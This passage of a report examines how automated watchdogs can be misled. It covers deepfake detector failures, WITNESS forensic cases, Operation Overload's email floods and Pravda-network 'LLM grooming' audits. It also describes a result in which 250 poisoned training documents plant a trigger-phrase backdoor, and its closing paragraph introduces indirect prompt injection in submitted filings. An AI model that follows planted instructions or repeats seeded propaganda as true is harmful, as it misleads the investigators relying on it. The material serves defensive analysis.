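| Detector | What it relies on | AUC on an established benchmark | AUC on the new videos before reposting | AUC after five or more rounds |
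|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | Fine detail | 0.98 | 0.93 | About 0.5 |
| Skyra-RL | Vision-language model | 0.74 | 0.63 | About 0.57 |
| D3 | Changes between frames | About 0.69 | About 0.69 | About 0.69 |

WaveRep was excellent on clean files but no better than guessing after five rounds. Skyra-RL's performance fell more on unfamiliar generators and subjects than under compression. D3's performance hardly changed, but it was poor throughout. Its scores for real and fake videos overlapped so much that, at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only about 1% of the fakes, no better than chance.

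Detectors can also mistake real videos for fakes. Liu and colleagues included genuine footage with common camera flaws, such as focus that drifts in and out or grain in low light. D3 wrongly flagged these videos at a rate 39 percentage points higher than other real videos. Shaky phone footage of a police beating at night would probably have several of these flaws.

Ivy-xDetector, which uses a vision-language model to judge the content of a scene, caught only about a third as many fakes among CCTV footage and scenes of war, crime and disasters as among other scenes. Liu and colleagues think this is because real footage of these kinds is also chaotic and of poor quality. People also did poorly in a small test with 22 clips. The 212 students and 13 AI specialists who took it were right about 55% of the time, the same score they would have got by calling every clip fake.

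Older benchmarks didn't reveal these problems, partly because detectors could pass them by relying on differences unrelated to fabrication. For example, if all the real videos in a collection have one frame rate and all the fakes have another, a detector can score well by using the frame rate alone. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that much of the field's apparent progress comes from such shortcuts.

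### Detectors that keep retraining

Detectors also become less accurate over time because each new generator leaves different traces. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, an early test using fakes that had circulated on social media, the AUC of open-source detectors was 45–50% lower than on academic benchmarks. The best commercial detector reached an AUC of 0.90 on images and 0.79 on video.

Newer detectors do somewhat better on the same material. The company BitMind runs a continuous competition that rewards some participants for fakes that fool the current detectors and others for detectors that catch them. It builds its product from the winning entries. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports that the April 2026 version of the product reached 0.915 on images and 0.822 on video. The constant retraining seems to help. On fakes from generators that an earlier version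 had not been trained on, later versions raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video.

Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, so they were testing their own product. Their detector also had an advantage over the commercial detectors in the original test, because by 2026 the fakes were about two years old and developers had had time to learn from similar ones. The score also depends on the choice of test, as the same detector scored above 0.99 on WildRF, another collection of images from social media.

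For a watchdog, the most useful figure is the detector's catch rate when false alarms are kept low. At a false positive rate of 1%, BitMind's detector caught only 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024. The practical effect depends on the share of videos that are fake. The table compares 1,000 videos from a general stream, of which 1% are fake, with 1,000 disputed videos, of which half are fake.

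| 1,000 videos | Fakes caught | Real videos flagged | Precision | Chance that an unflagged video is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fakes | 2.4 | 9.9 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 500 fakes | 120 | 5 | 96% | 43% |

In the general stream, four out of five alerts are wrong. Among the disputed videos, an alert is strong evidence of a fake, but the absence of an alert lowers the chance that a video is fake only from 50% to 43%.

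The example assumes that both error rates are the same in each group. Disputed videos have often been reposted more than others, so the detector might do worse on them.

### The cases of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

Some of the best evidence about detectors outside the laboratory comes from WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video. In March 2023 it launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with forensic experts. Its pilot drew on about 40 experts from research and business, according to GIJN.

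A local group sends in a suspicious file, and teams of experts analyse it with their own tools and judgement. Some teams decline a case if the file's quality is too poor for a reliable answer. WITNESS then explains the findings in plain language, including why they might be wrong, so the group can use them in its reporting.

WITNESS analysed the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025, which numbered over 40 according to its *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*. In 36% of the cases, some of the most advanced tools available gave no reliable result. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that 64% of the cases concerned audio, 31% video and 5% images. In a third of all cases, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing related accounts.

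The 36% is not a failure rate for detectors in general, because the sample is small and the Force takes on what WITNESS's *Expression of interest* calls "some of the most difficult deepfake cases". But its experts also have better tools than most newsrooms. In a Mexican case, journalists tried several public detectors on a photograph of President López Obrador and on a version altered to show him with the drug trafficker El Chapo. The tools contradicted each other, and one flagged the original as manipulated, while the Force's experts reached a clear answer.

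#### Too little left to analyse

In June 2025, the Force received a video of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran. According to *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025), someone had filmed CCTV footage as it played on a monitor. Filming a screen creates a new file without the original's metadata and with much of its fine detail blurred or replaced. Detection was also harder because many detectors examine faces, so they are ineffective on footage of explosions. Wojciak and anlen do not say whether the strike footage was genuine.

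Low resolution alone can prevent detectors from telling whether a clip is real. One clip seemed to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks with Ukraine. Detectors usually handle footage of people better than footage of explosions, but the resolution of this clip was too low for the Force's tools to reach a conclusion.

In audio, background noise and overlapping voices can hide the signs of manipulation. A recording from Sudan supposedly captured military leaders ordering attacks on civilians over a walkie-talkie. Radio transmission changes the frequencies in a voice, and the detectors had been trained on other kinds of recordings. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a leaked clip from Cambodia in which a former prime minister supposedly ordered an assassination, but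 some tools could not process Khmer. Experts who don't speak the language are also less likely to notice when a tool is wrong.

Training on the right material can fix some of this. After several noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria, some of the Force's teams updated their models to handle background noise. But no developer can collect examples of every language and type of recording in advance.

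#### A blur and a red circle

In Georgia, a video served as evidence in a legal case against protesters. A detector flagged it as AI-made because parts of the picture were blurred and a red circle marked a key area. The Force's experts recognised both as ordinary edits that directed attention to what mattered in the case.

The detector correctly flagged the file as altered, but that did not mean the events were false. Human rights groups often blur faces to protect witnesses, so a watchdog that discarded every altered video would lose some of its most sensitive evidence. It would do better to check which part of the picture has changed and whether the change affects what the video seems to show.

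#### Comparing voices

When a recording sounds like a particular person, fact-checkers need to find out both whether AI made it and who is speaking. A leaked phone call in Georgia appeared to record the cleric Dorote Yurashvili withdrawing his support for protests. Fact-checkers asked the Force both questions, because an AI detector would not catch a human impersonator.

Voice comparison can help with both. When a leaked recording supposedly captured the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure discussing his influence over the country's media, one team made its own AI copy of his voice and compared it with the recording. The team therefore had a known fake to work with, as well as real samples of his speech.

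Such a comparison helped settle a case about Evo Morales, a former president of Bolivia. The Force had only a recording of the leaked audio playing on another device, which is as bad for a detector as a filmed screen. A native Spanish-speaking linguist identified speech rhythms and grammatical features that helped confirm the recording was authentic. These features survive compression and re-recording much better than faint acoustic traces do. But a good mimic or a carefully written script might reproduce some of them, so a match is more convincing when other evidence supports it.

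WITNESS drew on its experience to create the TRIED benchmark, an unscored checklist for judging detection tools. It covers performance in real conditions, clear explanations, access, fairness, regular updates and how well a tool fits with other methods of verification. Clear explanations matter because a fact-checker who receives only a confidence score cannot tell whether a detector reacted to a false face or a red circle.

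### A satellite image of the wrong base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked American bases around the Persian Gulf. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had completely destroyed a large American-made early warning radar in Qatar. The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, then posted two satellite images on X that supposedly showed the radar before and after the attack. The post received more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026), and the images spread in several languages.

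The "before" image was genuine but showed a US naval base in Bahrain, not a radar in Qatar. DW matched it to a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025. The "after" image was an altered version of the same picture. Researchers told AFP that the cars were in exactly the same positions in both (Taipei Times, 2026), which would be very unlikely if the pictures had been taken at different times, especially with an attack in between. Some buildings had changed shape, and extra ones had appeared at the top and bottom of the frame.

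In *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, Summers (2026) checked the same pair of images after other users posted them. Google's detector found a SynthID watermark, indicating that Google's AI had produced all or part of the picture. The watermark and the parked cars are separate evidence, so the conclusion would hold even if one of them were wrong.

#### The damage was real

The base in the picture had in fact been hit, but the real damage differed in detail from the damage in the fake. Beaule (2026) reports in *What satellite images reveal about damage to US bases in the Gulf* that Planet Labs images from 1 March showed several large buildings and two satellite communications terminals destroyed there.

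The radar in Qatar had been hit too. Sam Lair, the researcher who later criticised Planet's restrictions, published one of the company's images on 3 March. It showed debris from one of the radar's three antenna faces and water from firefighting. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* treats this image as confirmation of the damage. Later photographs from the ground appeared consistent with it, according to The Aviationist (2026). The attack was real, but this evidence does not establish the Revolutionary Guard's claim that it completely destroyed the radar.

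A fake image is evidence about the person who made or shared it. Whether it also says anything about the event depends on when such people produce fakes:

odds of the event after seeing the fake = odds before × (chance of such a fake if the event happened / chance of such a fake if it did not)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the radar was hit, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If propagandists would have posted the fake in either case, the fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 60%. If they were twice as likely to post it when the radar had not been hit, the fraction is 1/2 and the odds fall to 0.75 to 1, or about 43%. But the fraction can also be above 1, because a real attack creates demand for pictures, and fakes can meet that demand when satellite companies withhold their images.

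When a second fake picture of the radar circulated, Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, pointed out that it showed one octagonal antenna, whereas the real radar has three round ones. Thompson separately noted that nobody had yet confirmed the strike. An automated watchdog can likewise store its verdict on a picture separately from its verdict on the event. If a program that maps war damage finds a fake, it should remove the picture from its evidence but not mark the base as undamaged.

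### What a watermark can show

SynthID has become more useful as more companies have adopted it. OpenAI began adding it to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Google opened the SynthID detector to the public on 7 October, according to Romero's *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (2026).

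A missing watermark doesn't prove that a picture is real. The picture may come from a generator that doesn't add one, or the signal may have become too weak to read. OpenAI tells users that its verification tool doesn't detect content from other companies' generators and may miss some content from OpenAI's own. EBU Spotlight, a service of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that some tools are advertised as able to remove SynthID. A government that wants to deceive investigators can choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark, so checking for watermarks mostly catches people who take no precautions.

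Finding a watermark is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether someone used AI to invent a whole scene or only to remove a lamp post. The detector can also be wrong. Two weeks after Google's tool launched publicly, Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. The images appeared to be real, and Google updated the tool after the investigation.

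Full Fact did not report the five errors as a share of a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often the detector is wrong. But such an error is especially useful to a politician who wants to dismiss a damaging photograph, because it carries the authority of the company that designed the watermark.

### True recordings called fake

In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate made controversial promises in a public speech. When a video of the speech circulated, he dismissed it as a deepfake. The Force's experts concluded that the video was authentic. It showed the speech from several camera angles, with a large crowd and a sign language interpreter on the stage. In 2025, anlen considered such a scene almost impossible to fake.

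People other than the accused also claim that real media is AI-generated. During the war with Iran, an account on X claimed that the New York Times had published an AI-generated picture of a crowd in Tehran. Tuquero (2026) reports in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* that a photojournalist had taken the picture. Wojciak and anlen write that such false claims are growing even faster than AI manipulation, but they give no figures.

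Proving that a recording is authentic is harder than proving that someone has manipulated it. One clear sign, such as the parked cars in the Tehran Times image, can expose a fake. To show that a video is genuine by looking for such signs, an expert would have to rule out every way of making a fake, including ones that no detector can yet recognise. Detectors can miss fakes, and on compressed video they usually do. Even a perfect detector could establish only that AI was not involved. The speaker might still be an impersonator, or the caption might give the wrong date.

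Someone who denies that a recording is real only has to create doubt, and he can cite any detector result that supports him. Public detectors have wrongly flagged real footage as fake, including a video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar.

Most of the evidence that worked in Ghana came from outside any single file. A forger would have had to make several videos that matched in the speaker's movements, the crowd and the interpreter, and then have different people circulate them. Investigators can check whether videos match in this way, where and when each was filmed, and who posted it first. Cameras that sign a file as they record it can add evidence that the file is authentic, but only if the person filming had one.

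A watchdog can also ask a person who disputes a recording's authenticity to be specific. A candidate who says a video of his speech is fake should be able to say which words he didn't say and what he said instead. His campaign probably filmed the speech too, and could publish its own version.

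## Flooding the watchdog with material

A monitored party can overwhelm a watchdog by producing more material than the watchdog can handle. Fake evidence can serve this purpose even if it convinces nobody, because somebody still has to check it.

Flooding can target the people who review tips and alerts, so that they run out of time. It can also target the pages that an AI system retrieves when it searches the web, or the text that developers use to train a model. Reviewers can learn to ignore a sender, and a search tool can block a website, but it is much harder to remove something a model has already learned.

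### Emails that ask for a fact-check

Since at least August 2023, newsrooms and fact-checkers have received emails from supposedly concerned citizens asking them to check a story. The emails link to fakes, such as a video with the BBC's logo or a photograph of graffiti mocking Ukraine's president. The senders belong to the same pro-Russian campaign that makes the fakes. The campaign was described in *Operation Overload* by Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024), who worked at the Finnish software company CheckFirst and the nonprofit Reset Tech. They gave it that name because they thought its main aim was to overwhelm the people who study disinformation. Other researchers call it Matryoshka.

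A fake usually appeared first on Russian-language Telegram channels, then on websites aligned with the Kremlin. Next, fake accounts on X posted it and asked news organisations to verify it, and the emails came last. By then, a fact-checker who looked up the story would find it in several places and might think it was spreading by itself. The operators also combined fakes. One post paired a doctored photo of graffiti with a fake article about it attributed to the newspaper Le Parisien, so a fact-checker had two things to disprove.

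The operators apparently wanted the fact-checks too. When a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one sender with an assessment of the stories, the sender expressed respect for it and asked whether as many people as possible could see CORRECTIV's work. Atanasova and colleagues concluded that the campaign valued even coverage that debunked its stories, because a debunk also brings the story to new readers.

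One email is weak evidence, but the researchers also tracked how one fake spread, and the pattern is consistent with the email. Sharing peaked when the fact-checks came out and then stopped, apart from a few reposts weeks later. The peak alone means little, since fact-checkers tend to write about a story when it is spreading fastest. The sudden stop is stronger evidence, because real users would probably have lost interest gradually.

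By this measure, the campaign did well at first. Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news outlets covering a sample of about 50 fakes. Some stories attracted dozens of articles, so many organisations spent time repeating others' work.

#### How many emails?

Published figures for the number of emails range from 221 to 170,000 because they count different things.

| Period | Number of emails | What the figure counts |
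|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to May 2024 | 221 | Copies that 20 organisations gave the researchers |
| January to September 2024 | About 71,000 | Emails sent to nearly 250 organisations |
| September 2024 to May 2025 | Over 700 | Emails that the researchers recorded |
| September 2024 to May 2025 | Up to 170,000 | Emails sent to more than 240 recipients |

The jump from 221 to 71,000 mostly reflects better data. CheckFirst had obtained a database of about 245 targeted email addresses, according to Pieuvre.ca. Its subsequent update, *Operation Overload* (2024), gives the figure of 71,000, or slightly more than one email per address per day. The new data also showed that someone had sent emails from a home internet connection in Russia, which is good evidence of the operators' location but weaker evidence of who employed them.

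The two figures for 2024–2025 come from the same research. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, the third report in the series, records over 700 emails. Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* gives the total of up to 170,000. The larger figure probably comes from assuming that every email went to all 240 recipients on the list, since 700 times 240 is 168,000.

A further figure, more than 800 organisations, refers to X, where CheckFirst counted nearly 2,400 posts aimed at them.

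For a single newsroom, the number of emails it receives matters more than the total. Seven hundred emails in nine months is fewer than three a day. An editor who recognises them can delete them in seconds, but one who investigates each story could lose most of the working day.

#### Faster production with AI

The campaign produced 230 different fakes between July 2023 and June 2024, then 587 in the eight months to May 2025, nearly four times as many per month. The researchers told Gilbert that free AI tools had driven the increase and that the operators had used such tools for most of the newer fakes. In one video, a cloned voice made the French academic Isabelle Bourdon seem to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD. In the original, she was talking about a prize she had won.

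The earlier fakes took more work. A forensics expert who examined the graffiti photographs for Atanasova and colleagues thought a designer had probably drawn the graffiti and blended it into pictures of real walls. The operators reused these images in videos, screenshots and emails, perhaps because they were hard to make. AI makes such reuse less necessary, which could make the fakes harder to link to one campaign.

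In *AI-powered Propaganda Operation “Overload”*, the fact-checking group Debunk.org analysed 339 emails it had received. It found that over 80% of the visual material was disinformation and over half was altered or AI-generated, so some of the disinformation must have misled by other means, such as a false caption on a real picture.

### Why the emails lost their effect

Fact-checkers in Southeast Europe still receive the emails but spend much less time on them, according to SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*. At first, staff at the Croatian organisation Faktograf took them for genuine questions. But the emails were repetitive and always in English. Vesna Radojević of the Serbian site Raskrikavanje described the same strong words, such as "scandal" and "shock", followed by photographs and a long list of links.

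Fact-checkers warned one another through a European network and passed examples to CheckFirst. Once one organisation had identified an email as part of the campaign, the others could ignore it. Fact-checkers also trained younger colleagues to recognise suspicious messages. Both measures took little effort, and the warnings prevented the duplicated work that had made the campaign so wasteful.

This evidence comes from interviews at a few organisations, and nobody measured how much time they saved. English emails may also stand out more in Serbia than in an international newsroom. Radojević also warned that after months of harmless emails, someone might click on a link that installs spyware.

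Social media platforms also became better at removing the fakes. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reports in *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) that X removed 73% of a sample of posts in the second quarter of 2025, up from 20% in the first. TikTok and Bluesky removed over 90%. ISD found little sign that real people engaged with the posts that remained. View counts can be misleading. CheckFirst and Reset Tech found 13 TikTok accounts whose videos had 3 million views, but ISD found accounts with more likes than views, which usually indicates bots.

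The campaign has continued anyway. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) reports that it has targeted German state and local elections since June 2026. The title of ISD's investigation, *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026), suggests that the operators had changed little. The campaign may survive partly because its staff need to impress their funders. Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and they can cite a published debunk as proof of attention even if no reader believed the story.

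This makes it hard to decide when to debunk a fake publicly. ISD recommends covering the campaign only if a fake reaches many real users, the tactics change, or large datasets reveal patterns that help people detect the campaign. CheckFirst advises journalists who mention a fake to explain the campaign behind it. Staying silent is also risky, because a story that seems obscure now may spread later with no correction available.

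### What 20,000 decoys do to a watchdog

The same arithmetic applies to the people who review an automated watchdog's alerts. In the earlier example, a watchdog that checked 1,000 items a day produced 9 true alerts and 9.9 false ones. A team able to review 50 alerts a day would have time for all of them.

Suppose a monitored party now adds 20,000 decoys a day, and the watchdog flags them at the same 1% rate as other innocent items. This adds 200 false alerts, for a total of 218.9. Only 9 are true, so precision falls from 48% to about 4%. If the team picks 50 alerts at random, the number of real cases it can expect to find is:

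50 × 9 / 218.9 ≈ 2

The software still has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it would pass a standard test. But the team misses about seven of the nine real cases the software flagged, and the backlog grows by about 169 alerts a day.

The number of decoys matters less than how many the watchdog flags. If the monitored party knows what triggers an alert well enough to design decoys that do so half the time, 400 of them would do as much damage as 20,000 that rarely do. This is another reason to keep exact thresholds secret.

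#### Grouping and filtering

Most floods contain many copies, because inventing stories takes more effort than sending them. Operation Overload sent tens of thousands of emails but used only a few hundred different fakes. Software can compare texts and images and group near-copies, so a reviewer checks each story once. If the 200 false alerts in the example come from 20 stories, grouping reduces the total to check from 218.9 to 38.9. The team can then check everything and find all nine real cases.

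A watchdog can also filter alerts by the source's reputation, for example by whether its earlier reports turned out to be true. The table compares grouping with two hypothetical filters. The moderate filter discards 90% of alerts from decoys and 30% of other alerts, while the strict filter discards 99% of alerts from decoys and 80% of the others.

| Situation | Alerts to check | Real cases found by the team | Precision |
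|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 18.9 | 9 | 48% |
| Flood, no defence | 218.9 | 2 | 4% |
| Flood, grouping | 38.9 | 9 | 23% |
| Flood, moderate filter | 33.2 | 6.3 | 19% |
| Flood, strict filter | 5.8 | 1.8 | 31% |

The strict filter has the highest precision of the defences in the table, but the team finds slightly fewer real cases with it than with no defence. An operator who looked only at precision would choose the worst option. The monitored party would also reach its goal without exhausting anyone, because the watchdog would discard the evidence itself.

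Filters discard real reports because witnesses often have no track record. A clerk who reports a bribe may write from a new, anonymous email account, as the senders in Operation Overload did. Someone who films soldiers attacking civilians may have posted nothing before. A filter that favours established sources also favours ministries and large companies, which may be the parties being monitored.

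Moving doubtful alerts to a second pile is safer than deleting them. With the strict filter, the team has time for about 44 more checks. If it used them on a random sample of the discarded alerts, it would find another 1.5 real cases on average. The operators could also use the sample to estimate how many real cases their filter was rejecting.

Grouping has weaknesses. If a party uses AI to write a different story for every decoy, there are no copies to group. If the software groups items by subject, it could put a genuine video of an air strike in a group with ten fakes of the same strike. A reviewer who checked one fake and dismissed the whole group would lose the genuine video. Grouping only copies of the same file or text avoids most of this risk.

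### The Pravda network and chatbots

Flooding the web with material can change what an AI system finds when it searches. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network probably exists mainly to influence AI models rather than human readers, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming.

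In March 2025, the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. A month later, for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the network.

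#### Why the two figures differ

The researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing the full set. They also wrote that NewsGuard's figure mixes answers that repeated a false claim with answers that identified it as disinformation. In their own audit, they counted an answer as support only if the chatbot confirmed the claim.

The choice of prompts probably explains only part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 prompts from NewsGuard's report, and these produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 supportive answers had come from these five, their rate of support would have been only 13%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as how the two groups coded the answers, which chatbots they tested and which of NewsGuard's prompts the second audit reused.

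The 5% figure has weaknesses too, since it rests on 13 questions in English, asked on a single day. Repeating each question 32 times shows how much the answers vary but doesn't make the 13 questions more representative.

For an automated watchdog, the average matters less than which prompts produced citations of the network. All 34 citations came from the ten prompts about narrow or obscure claims, such as details about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and none came from the three about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues reasonably conclude that most people are unlikely to see this material, because ordinary users seldom ask such narrow questions. But a watchdog that investigates a particular official, village or laboratory asks them all the time.

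Only four of the 34 answers that cited the network used it to support a false claim. But about a third of the others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", and a program that only records whether a fact is disputed would count those answers as evidence of a dispute.

#### Grooming or a shortage of other sources?

Alyukov and colleagues attribute these citations to data voids, which are subjects that reliable outlets have not covered. When a chatbot searches for such a subject, it uses whatever it finds. They argue that if the Pravda network had groomed the chatbots successfully, it would also have appeared in answers to broad questions. They add that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, so it doesn't seem to target data voids in particular.

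This is a good argument against the idea that the network has broadly changed how chatbots answer. We can infer less from it about the network's purpose, since someone who publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without having to find them first. A watchdog will also get the same wrong answer whether or not anyone filled the void on purpose.

Other Russian operators have planned to influence AI. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and phony think tanks meant to shape the answers of search engines and chatbots. The plans don't show that the agency succeeded, and a contractor has reason to promise its clients a lot.

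### Audits of newer models

Researchers have since tested newer models, with results that again depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as a failure.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated a claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Ten narrow and three widely debunked claims | 5% supported a claim |
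| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by a Russian foundation under EU sanctions | About 17% supported a claim, and 52% rebutted one |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated a claim, and 20–34% presented it as true |

InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models to questions about stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin set up. Besides the answers in the table, 31% used the foundation's stories without mentioning where they came from. These answers are a particular problem for a watchdog because it can't discount a source it can't identify.

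For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index deliberately tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on the hardest kind of question, about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media have hardly covered. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

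When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time and presented it as true 28% of the time. For Mistral, the figures were 20% and 48%. Of all 128 answers, Claude therefore presented a claim as true in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%. Claude's failure rate is 70% if every repetition counts as a failure, but about 20% if only claims presented as true count. The 2025 audits also differed on whether to count every repetition as a failure.

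The high percentages are a better guide for a watchdog that works on places with few reporters than for ordinary users, whose experience they don't describe. GDI left out the easy questions, so the percentages also don't show that chatbots have become worse since 2025.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. According to GDI, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that it could find only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. Across eight answers, Mistral ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. A watchdog that asked only once would record whichever answer it got. Asking repeatedly would reveal the uncertainty, but even eight matching answers would not independently confirm the capture if they all relied on the ministry's statement.

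#### Blocking the websites

GDI also tested Claude with a list of 191 blocked sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed between the two conditions, at 10 and 13 out of 34. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from blocking, and the claims may also have reached the model through sites that weren't on the list.

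A blocklist also covers only known sites, and a campaign can open new ones. Blocking a site can remove useful evidence too. For example, an investigator may need to know what the Russian defence ministry said about Volnoye, and an answer can include that statement as long as it identifies the ministry as the source.

Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to content from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). This does not show that the chatbots endorse the content, since a chatbot may quote an outlet to rebut it.

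### How suppression creates a data void

Some data voids arise because few people care about a subject. A powerful party can also create one by stopping others from publishing. It can expel reporters, threaten witnesses, close a newspaper or withhold satellite images, then publish its own account.

Suppose 400 independent reports and 100 pages of government propaganda cover an event. If a search tool picked ten pages at random, about two would be propaganda. If the government suppressed all but two of the independent reports, its pages would make up 98% of the total, so nearly all ten results would be propaganda. To reach 98% by flooding alone, it would have to publish 20,000 pages. Real search tools favour pages that score well for reliability, which makes flooding harder still, but they can't return reports that were never published.

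Suppression therefore makes a small flood much more effective. One party can also do the suppressing and another the flooding, as when Iran's own pictures helped fill the gap left by American restrictions on satellite images.

Journalists and researchers can shrink a data void by publishing something reliable about a neglected subject. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to do this in advance, and that search engines warn users when a query falls into a void and pass the warning on to chatbots. But a reporter who has been expelled can't fill the void. The watchdog then needs to be able to state that it found no independent reports. Its operators can make this easier by having the software count a claim's separate origins, so that 50 copies of one press release count once.

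### What reaches the training data

A chatbot can repeat a false claim without searching the web if it learned the claim in training. Many developers, especially outside the leading labs, rely for training data on Common Crawl, a public archive that releases copies of roughly 2 billion web pages a month. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found that the archive contained only 37 pages from the English-language site of the Pravda propaganda network in November 2024. A year later, it contained about 40,000.

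The site gives crawlers a complete list of its pages, which makes the pages easy to copy. Common Crawl also began visiting the site much more often in late 2024, so the increase reflects more frequent crawling as well as the network's output.

Forty thousand pages are a tiny share of the archive, but they could be a large share of its material on an obscure subject. DFRLab argues that these pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers about issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training a model.

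To find out which articles a model had seen in training, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. A model that reproduces the rest almost word for word has probably been trained on the article. They could not use this test for the Pravda network's articles, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its material.

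They could test older propaganda:

- The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had copied the article at least 17 times that year.
- The researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
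- Many articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, never reached the archive. The sites loaded their text with a script that the crawler doesn't run, so it saved empty pages. Some press releases on the same sites used a simpler format and did get through, and the model reproduced one from Chinese state television.

The number of archived pages is therefore a poor guide to what a model learns. Repetition, filtering and how a website is built may matter more. The test also measures whether a model can reproduce an article's wording, which is different from whether it treats the article's claims as true. A model may reproduce the RT article but label its claims false when asked about them. It may also have learned a claim from Reliable Russian News without memorising any article.

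#### The 250-document result

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a particular trigger phrase. Larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, needed hardly more documents than small ones. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

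The 250-document result doesn't show how many documents it would take to plant a false belief. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so the model hasn't learned any other response to it. A false claim about Ukraine would compete with all the other text about Ukraine in the training data, so the number of documents needed could grow with the amount of accurate text on the subject. The model would also have to repeat the claim in response to many differently worded questions, and keep doing so after its developers had trained it further to give accurate answers.

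The comparison is closer for a data void, a subject on which a model has almost no other material. If a few hundred false articles are about a village or a minor official, for example, there may be little to contradict them.

DFRLab recommends that developers check public archives for known propaganda and remove it before training. This would be cheaper than retraining a finished model, and it would help smaller developers most, since they are less likely to have strict filters. But a developer who removed every site with a poor reputation could also remove the only local reports about a place that larger outlets ignore, which would make the data void worse.

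## Instructions hidden in submitted documents

Filings, annual reports and bids go straight to the watchdog, and the monitored party usually writes them. This gives the party a more direct route than a false article on the web, which influences a watchdog only if a search tool or a developer picks it up. If a language model reads the document, the party can try indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in a document so that an AI system reading it treats the text as an instruction.

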